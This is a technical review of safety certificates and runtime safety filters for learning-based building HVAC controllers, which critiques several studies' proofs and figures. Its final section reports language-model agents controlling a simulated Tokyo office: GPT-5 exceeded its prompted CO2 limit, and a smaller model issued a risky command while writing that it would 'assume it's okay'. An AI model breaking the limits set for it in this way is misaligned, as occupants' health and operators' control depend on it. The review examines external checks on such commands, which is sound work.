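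König and colleagues tried this on two textbook control problems. In CartPole, a policy balances a pole on a moving cart. None of the policies with a near-maximal average reward was proven safe for the full 200 steps, and one was proven safe for only 27, so average reward was a poor guide to safety. They then retrained the failing policies from states a few steps before each failure, which raised the average number of steps proven safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7. In MountainCar, where a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley, retraining produced policies that provably reached the goal in 53 of 60 cases. Both problems have known equations, no disturbances and at most four state variables, which makes them much easier than a building.

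### A certificate from limits on sensitivity

A tree's commands jump at every threshold. The output of a typical neural-network policy has no jumps, and this allows a different kind of proof. A function f has a Lipschitz constant L if

|f(a) − f(b)| ≤ L |a − b| for all inputs a and b.

Two outputs never differ by more than L times the difference between their inputs. In the example room, with the same heating and weather, two starting temperatures 1 °C apart are 0.9875 °C apart after one step, so the constant L for temperature is 0.9875. The constant for heater power is 0.125 °C per kilowatt.

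Limits like these make it possible to extend what is known about one situation to similar ones without simulating them. If a simulated room reaches 23 °C, and the final temperature of a slightly different room can't differ from that by more than 0.3 °C, then the second room must end up between 22.7 and 23.3 °C.

Oussama Ziadi and colleagues used this idea in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*. They simulated an eight-zone residential test site in Ben Guerir, Morocco, with EnergyPlus. Every ten minutes, their policy reads 84 quantities and chooses a heating and a cooling setpoint for each zone. The safe set is 20 to 26 °C in all eight zones. From the record of a simulated year, they calculate a buffer:

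r = L_z ε_z + L_o ε_o + L_u L_π ε_x + L_w ε_w

Each L is a Lipschitz constant, and each ε is a covering radius, the greatest distance from any possible situation to the nearest recorded one. The subscript z stands for the eight zone temperatures, o for the policy's other 76 inputs, x for all 84 inputs, u for the setpoints, π for the policy and w for the disturbances.

By the theorem, the safe set is forward invariant if two conditions hold. The buffer r must be less than 3 °C, which is half the width of the safe set, and every recorded next temperature must lie between 20 + r and 26 − r. The proof relies on any situation having a recorded one nearby, with next temperatures that differ by at most r. Since the recorded next temperature is at least r inside the limits, the other temperature can't cross them.

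| Source of difference | Lipschitz constant | Covering radius | Contribution to buffer (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zone temperatures | 34.616 | 0.0107 °C | 0.372 |
| Other quantities | 309.970 | 0.00089 | 0.277 |
| Policy's setpoints | 13.517 × 8.298 | 0.00296 | 0.332 |
| Disturbances | 160.282 | 0.00010 | 0.016 |

The contributions add up to a buffer of 0.997 °C. (Multiplying the rounded constants and radii gives 0.994 °C.) Subtracting the buffer from 3 °C leaves 2.003 °C, which the researchers report as the certified safety margin.

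The 2.003 °C margin is half the width of the band from 20.997 to 25.003 °C, where the theorem needs the recorded temperatures to be. It doesn't show that the rooms stay 2 °C away from their limits, and it would be the same if none of the recorded temperatures were in the band. As evidence that they are, the researchers report that every zone stayed between 20 and 26 °C all year. That result doesn't establish the condition, because a recorded temperature of 20.5 °C would be consistent with it but outside the band.

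### Whether the assumptions hold

The policy's own constant, 8.298, is an upper limit that holds for all inputs, derived from the network's weights by a method called LipSDP. EnergyPlus has no formula from which the building's constants could be derived in the same way, so Ziadi and colleagues estimated them from the simulated record. They looked for pairs of situations that differed mainly in one respect, such as the setpoints. For each pair that differed in setpoints, they divided the difference in the next temperatures by the difference in the setpoints, and they kept the largest ratio.

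A Lipschitz constant has to hold for all pairs, including those that never occurred in the simulation. If the sampled pairs are identical in every other respect, the largest ratio among them can be smaller than the true constant but not larger. Any error in the estimate is therefore unsafe, because a constant that is too small makes the buffer too small.

The pairs didn't match perfectly, which adds another error that could be in either direction. Taken literally, the constant of 34.6 means that a 1 °C difference between zone temperatures could grow to 34.6 °C in ten minutes, but heat doesn't behave that way. Other quantities may have changed at the same time. The 84 quantities also leave out the temperature inside the walls, which affects how fast a room cools. The covering radius for all 84 quantities is smaller than the radius for eight of them, which is impossible if both use the same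 units. The researchers must have rescaled some of the quantities, and it's hard to say what the constants mean without knowing how.

Kazemi, Majumdar and colleagues (2022) describe a better way to estimate the constant in *Data-Driven Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis*. They draw random pairs in batches, record the largest ratio in each batch and fit a statistical distribution to these maxima to find the value that no ratio should exceed. Ziadi and colleagues cite a later version of this work as a source for their approach. But Kazemi and colleagues warn that using the estimated constant directly in their construction would give no formal guarantee. They instead use it to decide how much margin their calculation needs, and they state a confidence level for the result.

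*Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020) adds a margin to the estimate so that it exceeds the true constant with a chosen probability. This probability is exact only in the limit of infinitely many samples. When a proof needs several constants, the paper multiplies their probabilities, so four constants at 95% each would give about 81% overall. The method also requires independent samples, and successive records from one simulated year are far from independent.

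The covering radii are a more serious problem than the constants. Samari and colleagues place a ball around each sample and require the balls to cover the whole set of possible states. Knuth and colleagues measure how far any point in the region can be from the nearest sample. Ziadi and colleagues instead measured how far any record is from the nearest other record, which can be a very different distance. Suppose a simulation recorded room temperatures of 20.0, 20.1, 25.0 and 25.1 °C. Each record has a neighbour 0.1 °C away, so the calculated radius is 0.1 °C, but a room at 22.5 °C is 2.4 °C from the nearest record. Adding a second copy of the four records would reduce the calculated radius to zero without adding any information about the building.

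A small radius of this kind can even be a sign of narrow data, because a policy that holds temperatures steady produces records that are close together. The researchers observe that policies trained to save more energy let temperatures move closer to the comfort limits and have larger radii, and that certification therefore needs a policy trained mainly for comfort.

Covering the safe set properly would require records within 0.0107 °C of every temperature in it, so some would have to start at about 20.01 °C or lower. The theorem would then require those zones to reach 20.997 °C ten minutes later, but the example room's heater could warm the room by only 0.25 °C in that time, even if no heat escaped. A lightly built room with a powerful heater might warm fast enough. But if the simulated zones never came near 20 °C, the records don't cover a zone at that temperature, and the theorem doesn't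 apply there. The proof also needs a record with nearly the same disturbance, but the paper's covering condition includes only the 84 quantities.

The paper's main results also come from different policies. The policy that cut comfort violations by 67% compared with a rule-based controller still had at least one zone outside the comfort range for 15.4% of the year. A policy with a valid certificate would have no violations, provided it started inside the range. The researchers certified a retrained version, with 99% of the weight in its reward on comfort. The 2.4% energy saving comes from the earlier policy, so the certified policy's energy use is unknown.

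Ziadi and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They say the certificate's validity depends on the quality of the estimated constants and on the operating conditions that the record covers. They also note that the simulated equipment is idealised and the occupants follow a fixed daily schedule, and they plan to test the method on physical buildings. A simulated year with every zone inside the comfort range is still a good test result, though not a proof, and is much better than the rule-based controller's result.

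### Covering a building without trying everything

With correct constants and a true covering radius, the Lipschitz method does work on a small problem. Give the example room a policy that supplies 3 kW at 20 °C and reduces the heating evenly to zero at 24 °C, which is 0.75 kW less for each degree. The outdoor temperature is 0 °C. Adding the direct effect of temperature to its effect through the policy gives

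r = (0.9875 + 0.125 × 0.75) × ε = 1.081 × ε

We can now test eight temperatures, half a degree apart, from 20.25 to 23.75 °C. Every temperature in the safe set is within 0.25 °C of a tested one, so ε is 0.25 °C and the buffer is 0.27 °C. The hardest test starts at 20.25 °C with d at −0.5 kW, and the room goes to 20.29 °C, just above the required 20.27 °C. The other temperatures pass more easily, as do all eight with d at +0.5 kW. These sixteen calculations prove that the policy is safe at this outdoor temperature.

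The number of temperature combinations to cover rises quickly with more rooms. At eight temperatures per room, two rooms have 64 combinations and eight rooms have about 17 million. The 84 quantities in the Moroccan simulation, at eight values each, would have about 7 × 10^75, while a simulated year supplies 52,560 records. Samari and colleagues describe this exponential growth as a general weakness of methods that cover the possible states with a grid of samples.

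Known equations can remove the need for samples. Jouret, Saoud and Olaru (2023), in *Safety verification of Neural-Network-based controllers*, prove invariance for a neural network that controls a system with known linear equations. They check that the system does not move outwards at a small set of points on the boundary of the safe set. The later study by Ziadi and co-authors used estimated constants because EnergyPlus has no such simple equations. Simple RC models do have such equations, so this kind of proof could suit them.

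Formal work on buildings has mostly used models of that sort. *Benchmarks for cyber-physical systems* (2018) sets the problem of checking whether the temperatures in two connected zones stay within half a degree of 20 °C. The *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025), part of a regular comparison of verification tools, includes a test problem in which a single room starts between 19.5 and 20 °C and must stay between 17 and 23 °C despite random disturbances. *Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Infinite Networks with Unknown Models and Interconnection Topologies* (2025) deals with larger networks of rooms by constructing a certificate for each room and combining them. One of its algorithms takes about 0.05 seconds per room.

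Heat flow has a property called monotonicity, which can greatly reduce the computation needed for larger proofs. A system is monotone if raising any of its temperatures or inputs never lowers a later temperature. Di Natale and colleagues built part of this property into their neural network. In a monotone system, a verifier can often check only the extremes. For the example room with the gradual policy, every case falls between two extremes. The coldest is a room at 20 °C with the coldest weather and d at −0.5 kW, and the warmest is a room at 24 °C with the warmest weather and d at +0.5 kW.

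If the outdoor temperature ranges from −5 to 19 °C, the indoor temperature ends at exactly 20 °C in the coldest case and 24 °C in the warmest. Two calculations have proved the policy safe for the entire range of weather in which any controller could guarantee staying within these limits.

The policy must also preserve the property. In the example room, it does if it cuts the heating by no more than 7.9 kW per degree of warming. The two-leaf tree exceeds this limit because its heating drops from 3 kW to zero at 22 °C. When d is zero, a room that starts the step at 21.9 °C ends it at 22.0 °C, while one that starts at 22.1 °C ends at 21.8 °C. The earlier proof for that tree worked because it treated each leaf separately.

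Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, apply the property to much larger systems. They train a neural network to act as a barrier certificate, a function with low values at the permitted starting states and high values at all unsafe states. If the function's value can never rise past a threshold between the two as the system runs, the system never becomes unsafe. They prove that for a monotone system the function can be monotone too, so a program has to check it only at the edges of a finite number of cells. Under mild conditions, the number of simulator runs grows linearly with the number of state variables rather than exponentially.

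They certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000, but no building. Their theorem also requires every state above an unsafe one to be unsafe. This condition suits an upper temperature limit, but a comfort range also has a lower limit, which would need a second proof with the order reversed.

*Compositional abstraction refinement for control synthesis* (2017) finds that a model of an eight-room building with underfloor cooling is monotone, and uses this to calculate bounds on the temperatures the rooms can reach. Other equipment can make a building non-monotone. In the Moroccan simulation, the zones share one outdoor unit with limited capacity, so extra heating in one zone may leave less for another, which would then get colder. An engineer has to rule this out before relying on the two extreme cases.

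## Correcting unsafe commands while the building runs

A safety filter has to handle only the building's present condition and the command the AI has just proposed, whereas a proof in advance has to cover every condition the building could reach. The filter doesn't depend on an analysis of the policy, so the same filter can work with a small neural network or a very large one. However, it needs a model that stays accurate for as long as the AI is in control, and a fallback for when no safe command exists.

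### Changing the command as little as possible

Put the example room at 20.05 °C with 0 °C outside, and suppose the AI proposes 1 kW of heating. The filter predicts the result under the worst permitted disturbance, a draught that removes 0.5 kW. The room also loses 2.005 kW to the outside, so

T(next) = 20.05 + 0.125 × (1 − 2.005 − 0.5) = 19.86 °C

This is below the 20 °C limit, so the filter computes the command closest to the AI's proposal that meets the limit. Setting T(next) to 20 °C and solving for the heating power gives 2.105 kW, and the filter sends about 2.1 kW to the heater. If the AI had proposed 2.5 kW, the filter would have passed the command unchanged.

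The command must also leave a safe way to continue, and here it does. In the worst case, the room ends the step at exactly 20 °C. Holding it there against the same draught takes 2.5 kW, and the heater can supply 3 kW.

A filter sometimes needs to look more than one step ahead. Suppose the forecast shows five hours at −10 °C, followed by milder weather. Even with the heater at full power, the room must be at about 21.4 °C when the cold spell starts to guarantee that it stays above 20 °C. A filter that predicts only the next 15 minutes would let the room stay at 20.05 °C until the cold arrived, and by then the heater couldn't keep it above 20 °C.

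### The predictive safety filter

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, solve this problem by making the filter plan. Let u_L be the command that the learning controller proposes. At each step the filter searches for a sequence of N commands, u_0 to u_(N−1), that solves this problem:

minimise |u_L − u_0|

subject to x_(i+1) = f(x_i, u_i), with x_i in X and u_i in U, for every i from 0 to N − 1,

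and x_N in S_t,

where x_0 is the building's present condition. X contains the permitted conditions (20 to 24 °C in the example room) and U the commands that the equipment can carry out (0 to 3 kW). S_t is the terminal safe set, a set of conditions from which a known, simple controller can respect the limits for ever. A further constraint keeps the plan within conditions where the model is reliable.

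The filter applies only u_0. If the proposed command starts some safe plan, the minimum is zero and the command passes unchanged. The other commands in the plan are a backup. They show that a safe plan exists, and the filter can follow them if it can't find a new plan later.

For the example room, when the outdoor temperature is between −5 and 19 °C, the whole band from 20 to 24 °C can serve as the terminal safe set, with the gradual heating policy from the earlier proof as the simple controller. Planning one step ahead is then enough. When the forecast includes the −10 °C cold spell, the plan has to extend past the end of it.

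Within the limits, the filter doesn't have to save energy or keep anyone comfortable. Wabersich and Zeilinger argue that this makes a filter easier to design than a good controller, and that the same filter could check commands from a person.

### Why there is a plan at the next step

The backup plan ensures that a filter that accepts a command at 9:00 can still find a safe one at 9:15. Suppose for now that the model is perfect and the 9:00 plan has 20 commands. After the first command, the building is exactly where the plan predicted, so the other 19 still lead to the terminal safe set. If the filter can't find a new 20-step plan at 9:15, it looks for a 19-step plan, and the remaining 19 commands guarantee that at least one exists. If it keeps failing to find a full-length plan, it shortens the plan by one step each time until the building reaches the terminal safe set, where the simple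 controller takes over.

Wabersich and Zeilinger need to shorten the plan because their terminal controller may let the system leave the terminal set, as long as it never breaks the limits. If the controller always keeps the system in the set, the filter can add one of the controller's commands to the end of the old plan, so a full-length plan always exists.

In either case, each step's guarantee depends on the step before, so the filter must find a plan when it first starts. If a room has cooled to 16 °C overnight and the lower limit is 20 °C, no such plan exists and the guarantee doesn't begin until the room has warmed up.

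### Leaving room for errors

A building's real temperature never exactly matches the plan's prediction. Constraint tightening allows for this by calculating the plan with a narrower temperature range than the true limits, so that the real temperature stays within those limits despite prediction errors.

Consider a five-hour plan for the example room, with 20 commands fixed in advance. The model assumes d = 0, but the true value can be up to 0.5 kW in either direction. Each step adds up to 0.0625 K of error, and 98.75% of the earlier error remains. After i steps the error can be as large as

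e_i = 0.0625 × (1 − r^i)/(1 − r), with r = 0.9875

The margin at each end of the 4 K temperature band is 0.25 K after one hour and 1.11 K after five. The predicted temperature at the end of the plan must therefore lie between 21.11 and 22.89 °C, a range of only 1.8 K. After 41 steps, just over ten hours, the margins take up the whole band.

That calculation is too pessimistic, because the filter gets a new temperature reading every 15 minutes and can correct the heating. Wabersich and Zeilinger use the same formula with a smaller r, the factor by which some feedback rule could shrink an error in one step. Such a rule has to exist, but the filter never runs it. In the example room, a rule that adds 2 kW of heating for each degree below the plan would give r = 0.9875 − 0.125 × 2 = 0.7375. The error then never exceeds 0.24 K, however long the plan is, and about 3.5 K of the band remains. The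 corrections need spare heating power, so the planned commands have to stay between 0.48 and 2.52 kW.

Because the margins grow, a plan also still exists after an error. Step i + 1 of the old plan becomes step i of the new one, so its margin falls from e_(i+1) to e_i. The difference, 0.0625 × r^i, equals what remains of the largest possible first-step error after i steps of correction. The corrected old plan therefore still fits within the new limits.

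For a general nonlinear system, the guarantee is less specific. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that for any chosen margin, the filter works if the model error is small enough, but the theorem gives no number. They suggest choosing the margin by running random simulations until none breaks the tightened limits. They did this for a simulated pendulum that had to swing upright without overshooting. The learning controller broke the limits without the filter. With it, the controller never broke them and succeeded after eight attempts. The guarantee also holds only with a stated probability, which is the probability that the model error stays within its bound at every step.

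### A rule for one step at a time

A control barrier function can replace the long plan with a condition on the next step. It is a function h that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. For the example room's lower limit, h can be the margin T − 20. The filter accepts a command if

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) h(now), where 0 < γ ≤ 1

The margin can then shrink by at most a fraction γ in each step. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) defines h as a barrier function if every safe state has at least one available command that meets the condition. If the system always receives such a command, the safe set is forward invariant. This definition doesn't include disturbances, so in a building the condition has to hold under the worst permitted disturbance.

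With γ = 1, the room at 20.05 °C needs the same 2.1 kW as before. With γ = 0.2, the margin may shrink only from 0.05 to 0.04 K, which takes 2.43 kW. At 21 °C, γ = 1 lets the AI turn the heating off, while γ = 0.2 requires at least 1 kW. A small γ slows the room's approach to the limit, but it also makes the filter override many harmless commands. *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function* (2020) combines the condition with a planner.

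Finding a suitable h is the hard part. On a −10 °C night, a room just above 20 °C can't stay above 20 °C even at full power, so T − 20 isn't a barrier function in that weather. An engineer needs a different h that starts restricting commands while the room is still warm enough. Constructing it involves the same long-term calculation that a predictive filter repeats at every step.

### When no command is safe

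The filter may find no command that meets its safety constraints if a cold spell or a failed pump takes the building outside its assumptions, or if a room is already outside its limits when the filter starts. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) lists this infeasibility among the open problems for barrier filters, along with deadlock, in which the system gets stuck.

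At 20.05 °C inside and −10 °C outside, the example room would need 3.1 kW, but the heater supplies only 3 kW. Full power is the best response and leaves the room at 19.99 °C in the worst case. If the software's calculation failed and it passed on the AI's 1 kW command, the room could drop to 19.74 °C. The engineer has to specify the response in advance. For a comfort limit, the software should send the command that violates the limit least, then switch to the fallback controller if the problem continues. It should also tell the operators that the guarantee no longer applies.

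A standard way to find the least harmful command is to let the calculation exceed the limit but add a penalty for each degree of violation. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) explains that if the penalty per degree is above a certain threshold, the result is the same as with a strict limit whenever the limit can be met. When it can't be met, a higher penalty brings the result closer to the smallest possible violation. This method suits room temperature but is a poor choice for a limit that protects a compressor, where the safe response may be to shut the machine down.

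Limits can also conflict with each other. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility* (Jüni, Montazeri and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that limits a building's energy use when the grid operator requests it. The filter divides the remaining energy budget by the remaining time and caps the heating valve near that average, with a tolerance that shrinks towards the end of the period. It needs no model of the building because it only tracks the energy and time left.

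Jüni and colleagues report that the filter met every request from the grid in a simulated month, but discomfort rose from 100.56 to 103.56 kelvin-hours, where one kelvin-hour means being 1 K outside the comfort range for an hour. A simple thermostat rule that ignored the grid's requests scored 97.12. The word "safety" in the filter's name refers to the energy budget, which took priority over the occupants' comfort. Jüni and colleagues conclude that such grid requests may be inappropriate in extreme weather.

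### Separate models for safety and savings at Berkeley

*Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control* (Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues, University of California, Berkeley, 2011) avoids model predictive control's reliance on a single model by using two. The controller updates a learned model from new data and uses it to predict the cost of each plan. It checks whether the plan is safe using tightened limits and a fixed linear model with a stated error bound. Both models receive the same commands.

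In the example room, the learned model might estimate that five people are adding 0.5 kW of heat. At 22 °C, the controller can use this estimate to reduce the heating and save energy. At 20.05 °C, the learned model would predict that 1.5 kW is enough to hold the temperature, but the minimum set by the fixed model, which includes a margin for a draught, is still 2.1 kW. If the estimate is wrong, the error wastes energy or causes some discomfort within the limits, but it can't take the room below 20 °C.

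Aswani and colleagues prove that if a plan exists at the start, one exists at every later step and the system stays within its limits, however poor the learned model is. The safety check uses only the fixed model, so better data never loosen it. They defend this choice by arguing that a learned correction may itself be wrong, so a check that relied on it would need a wider margin. The proof assumes that the fixed model's error bound is correct and that sensors measure every quantity in the model. The second assumption is difficult to meet if the model includes the temperature inside the walls.

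The researchers used the method in two campus buildings. In a single room with ordinary household equipment, it cut energy use by up to 30% on warm days and up to 70% on cooler days, compared with the existing thermostat control. A variant saved an average of 1.5 MWh a day in a seven-floor building with offices, classrooms, laboratories and a coffee shop. In both buildings, the controller used only temperature measurements to estimate the heat from people, equipment and sunlight.

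The energy results are unusually valuable because they come from real buildings, but the paper doesn't report how many temperature violations occurred there. Its direct test of safety used a small quadcopter. The researchers deliberately made the learning unstable so that the learned model would be wrong, and the controller still kept the quadcopter from crashing into the ground. No one reports doing the same in the buildings to see whether the rooms stayed within their limits.

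### A constraint layer that shares the simulator's equations

*A Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning Framework for HVAC Optimization* (Hedayat, Ziarati and Manganelli, 2025) puts the correction inside the policy. The method builds on deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a standard learning algorithm for commands that can take any value in a range. Every five minutes, the policy chooses 15 commands for a simulated five-zone office. An added layer scales each command to the equipment's range and limits how fast it can change. For example, the supply air temperature must stay between 12 and 20 °C and can change by at most 1 °C per step.

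The layer enforces those two kinds of limit exactly. For humidity, equations predict the value one step ahead, and training penalises the policy if the prediction is physically impossible, such as a relative humidity above 100%. The layer doesn't block commands that lead to such predictions.

The main result is a 98.6% drop in violations of the physical constraints. The layer makes its predictions with the same heat and humidity equations as the simulator, and the researchers also used those equations to count violations. The drop therefore shows that the policy learned to satisfy them, but not how well the layer would work in a building that the equations describe poorly.

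The 98.6% reduction is also uncertain. It comes from removing the physics layer from the finished design, which raised violations from 12 to 847 per 10,000 steps. A separate comparison with ordinary DDPG shows a reduction of only 85%, from 2.6 violations to 0.4. The paper labels these counts as per 10,000 steps too, but its yearly totals of about 950 and 145 make sense only if the counts are per day, which converts to about 90 and 14 per 10,000 steps. The two comparisons then roughly agree on the full design, at 12 and 14, but differ on the unconstrained version, at 847 and 90. The 85% looks like the fairer figure, because the abstract describes the 98.6% as an improvement on unconstrained DDPG.

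In the same simulations, two versions of model predictive control had no violations, because their planner treats the limits as strict. When the researchers cut the chiller's capacity by 30% for four hours, the constrained policy's violations rose by 0.9 from the normal level of 0.4 a day. Occupants were still outside the comfort range for 62 hours a year, compared with 487 hours under a rule-based controller. Hedayat and colleagues note that the evidence comes from idealised simulations, and they propose testing with real control hardware next.

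### Comfort as a constraint or as a cost

In November 2026, Liebeskind and colleagues tested how much difference it makes to call comfort a constraint. They used a simulated house in Brussels from BOPTEST, a collection of detailed building simulations for comparing controllers. The 192 m² house has underfloor heating from a heat pump and no cooling. The controller sets how hard the heat pump works every 15 minutes. The comfort range is centred on 22.5 °C and is narrower when the family is at home.

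They compared model predictive control with two learning algorithms, DDPG and soft actor-critic (SAC). When comfort was a cost, each controller minimised energy use plus the comfort violation multiplied by a weight. They tried twelve weights from 0.02 to 2, and also trained the learning algorithms with a weight of 100. When comfort was a constraint, model predictive control used a weight of 1,000, high enough to enforce the comfort limits strictly whenever they were achievable. The learning algorithms used a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that rises during training as long as the average violation is above the permitted level, in this case zero. The table gives averages over three two-week test periods.

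| Controller | Treatment of comfort | Energy (kWh/m²) | Violation (kelvin-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PI controller | Follows a setpoint | 2.50 | 59.1 |
| Model predictive control | Cost, weight 2 | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| Model predictive control | Constraint | 2.30 | 4.3 |
| SAC | Cost, weight 2 | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| SAC | Cost, weight 100 | 3.10 | 3.8 |
| SAC | Constraint | 2.81 | 7.5 |
| DDPG | Cost, weight 2 | 2.13 | 14.3 |
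| DDPG | Cost, weight 100 | 2.83 | 5.2 |
| DDPG | Constraint | 2.76 | 12.7 |

Every controller with a comfort constraint violated it. Perfect comfort was impossible because the house had no cooling and could start a period outside the limits. The constraint therefore became a large penalty. In all ten training runs with a Lagrange multiplier, the multiplier rose to the researchers' cap of 100. SAC with a comfort penalty weighted at 100 had a smaller violation than any constrained controller.

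Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues list Lagrangian methods, barrier functions and layers that correct commands as ways to add the hard guarantees that reward penalties lack. The Brussels results are a reason to separate Lagrangian methods from the other two. A Lagrangian method limits the average violation over many runs, and Kushwaha and Biron point out that this is weaker than a limit at every step. A policy can perform badly on a few days and still meet the average limit if it performs very well on the rest.

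The last improvements in comfort took a lot of energy. Compared with a weight of 2, the constraint raised energy use by about 7% for the planner and by 30 to 33% for the learning algorithms. In this house, the planner used roughly 13 kWh more for each kelvin-hour of discomfort avoided. At weights between 0.05 and 0.4, the same improvement took less than 1 kWh. An owner might reasonably decide that the extra comfort isn't worth the energy, but a limit that protects people or equipment can't be relaxed to save energy.

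Half of the ordinary controller's violation came in the two hours after the comfort range changed, because it didn't start heating the slow-warming floor in advance. The constrained planner avoided most of this by predicting ahead, and still used 8% less energy. It took an average of 4.3 seconds per step, fast enough for commands sent 15 minutes apart.

The planner also had advantages that it wouldn't have in a real building. Its forecasts of weather and occupancy were exact, and the researchers had fitted its model to the same simulation that the planner controlled. The model's typical error was only 0.25 K over two weeks of data that they hadn't used for fitting.

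## Checking the commands of language-model agents

A safety filter can check a language-model agent's commands just as it checks any other controller's. The agent's instructions can state the limits, but Neubauer and colleagues conclude from their 66 studies that instructions alone can't enforce them. Software outside the agent must enforce them. It can simulate a command's effects or refuse any command that breaks a fixed rule.

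### From text to numbers

An agent writes its command as text, so software has to convert the text to numbers before the command can be checked. Shioda, Terashima and Nagai (2026), in *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model*, did this for a simulated four-zone office in Tokyo. One central unit cools the air for all four zones, and a damper at each zone sets how much air it gets. Opening one damper changes the pressure in the ducts and the airflow available to the other zones.

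Every five minutes, the language model receives the zone temperatures, carbon dioxide levels, outdoor conditions and its previous command. It returns seven numbers, four for the zone dampers and one each for the outdoor-air damper, the chilled-water valve and the fan speed. A parser rejects the answer if a number is missing, and moves any number outside its permitted range to the nearest permitted value. The model also writes out its reasoning, which the software stores but never acts on.

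A command can pass these tests and still be a bad one. In one logged step, a small model, gpt-oss-20b, was controlling the system when a zone had reached 27.3 °C, above the comfort range of 25 to 27 °C. That zone's damper and the chilled-water valve were already fully open. The model lowered the fan speed from 0.70 to 0.60 and the outdoor-air damper from 0.60 to 0.05, the lowest value allowed. All seven numbers in the command were in range, but the model's reasoning left open whether the zone would get enough cooling: "we don't have dynamic model. We'll assume it's okay."

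### GPT-5 over five summer days

Shioda and colleagues compared five controllers using real Tokyo weather from five weekdays, 28 July to 1 August 2025. The baseline followed rules adapted from Guideline 36, a standard set of control sequences published by ASHRAE. TD3 is a reinforcement-learning policy trained in the same emulator for 10,000 simulated days. GPT-5 had no training on the building, only a written description of the equipment, the limits and the main physical trade-offs. The other two controllers were the small model before and after an attempt to improve it.

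| Controller | Electricity (kWh) | Outdoor air (kg) | Time within 25–27 °C (%) | Time within 1,000 ppm CO2 (%) | Highest CO2 (ppm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 417.2 | 69,378 | 90.1 | 97.3 | 1,083 |
| TD3 | 398.6 | 73,472 | 97.6 | 99.98 | 1,007 |
| GPT-5 (first of three runs) | 388.2 | 63,963 | 97.4 | 95.0 | 1,033 |
| gpt-oss-20b, before | 440.7 | 72,124 | 83.0 | 88.2 | 1,201 |
| gpt-oss-20b, after | 443.6 | 71,842 | 79.8 | 87.5 | 1,180 |

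GPT-5 used 6.8 to 7.4% less electricity than the rule-based controller across its three runs. It also brought in about 8% less outdoor air, and carbon dioxide stayed within the limit for only 92.7 to 95.0% of the occupied time. Outdoor air in a Tokyo summer is hot and humid, so bringing in less of it reduces the need for cooling. The study didn't separate this effect from the others, so it is unknown how much of the saving came from reduced ventilation. TD3 saved 4.5% while bringing in more outdoor air than the baseline.

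The researchers instructed GPT-5 to keep carbon dioxide at or below 1,000 ppm and never above 1,050. They had added the higher figure after early runs in which the model kept levels near 900. In the three full runs, carbon dioxide never went above 1,033 ppm, but it exceeded 1,000 for 5 to 7% of the occupied time. No software enforced either limit. The model's ventilation depended partly on the prompt's wording, which is a weak basis for enforcing an important limit.

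The three runs also used electricity differently, even though the instructions, weather and starting conditions were identical. Total electricity varied by only 0.6%, but the pump used anywhere from 23 to 36 kWh and the fan from 35 to 47 kWh. Approving the commands of one run is therefore little evidence that the commands of the next will be acceptable, so a check has to examine each command as the agent issues it.

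### Simulating what follows from a command

To score a command, Shioda and colleagues restore the emulator to the exact condition in which the language model proposed it. They apply the command for five minutes and then let TD3 control the office until it closes at 18:00, with the same weather and the same people in the rooms. This simulated run is a rollout. Its score is the total reward

G = r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + …, with γ = 0.995

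where r_0 is the reward for the first five minutes, r_1 for the next five, and so on. The reward is higher for temperatures near 26 °C and lower for high carbon dioxide and electricity use. The emulator has no randomness, so one rollout gives the exact score.

The score is exact only for this emulator, this reward and a future that the researchers already know. It also assumes that TD3 takes over after five minutes. Like the backup plan in a predictive safety filter, the rollout shows how well a competent controller could do after the command. If the agent stays in control and follows one bad command with another, the score doesn't reflect the later ones.

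A single total is also a poor safety check because an improvement in one quantity can offset a violation in another. In this reward, letting carbon dioxide in the stuffiest zone rise from 950 to 1,050 ppm reduces the reward per minute by as much as drawing an extra 2.4 kW of power. The whole system draws about 8 kW on average. A command that broke the ventilation limit but saved 3 kW could therefore score higher than one that kept to it. A filter built on rollouts should compare the highest carbon dioxide level and the most extreme temperatures in the simulated run with their respective limits.

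A rollout took 0.88 seconds on an ordinary computer processor. A controller that sends a command every five minutes could run about 340 rollouts between commands, so this method looks fast enough to check live commands, at least for a building this small. It would be harder to use in a real building, because the emulator starts each rollout from quantities that no sensor in the office measures, such as the pressures inside the ducts.

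### How a correlation of 0.9995 can mislead

Shioda and colleagues wanted a faster way to score thousands of commands for training. TD3's training had produced a critic, a neural network that estimates the same total reward from the measurements and the command. Each estimate takes about 0.09 milliseconds, roughly 9,500 times faster than a rollout.

The test of the critic covered 30 situations, taken at ten times of day on each of three days. The small language model proposed 16 commands for each situation, and 470 remained after duplicates and invalid answers were removed. Across all 470, the critic's estimates and the rollout scores had a correlation of 0.9995, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. But the critic picked the best command in only 7 of the 30 situations.

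Both results are correct because they measure different things. A rollout that starts at 08:20 adds up nearly ten hours of rewards, while one that starts at 17:20 adds up only 40 minutes, so their totals are very far apart whatever the command. Commands proposed for the same moment each apply for only five minutes before TD3 takes over, so their totals are close.

Suppose, for example, that three morning commands have true totals of 300.0, 300.2 and 300.4, and three afternoon commands have 20.0, 20.2 and 20.4. A critic estimates them, in the same order, as 300.4, 300.2 and 300.0 for the morning and 20.4, 20.2 and 20.0 for the afternoon. It ranks both groups in reverse, so it would pick the worst command each time. The correlation between its estimates and the true totals over all six commands is still above 0.9999, because nearly all the variation comes from the time of day.

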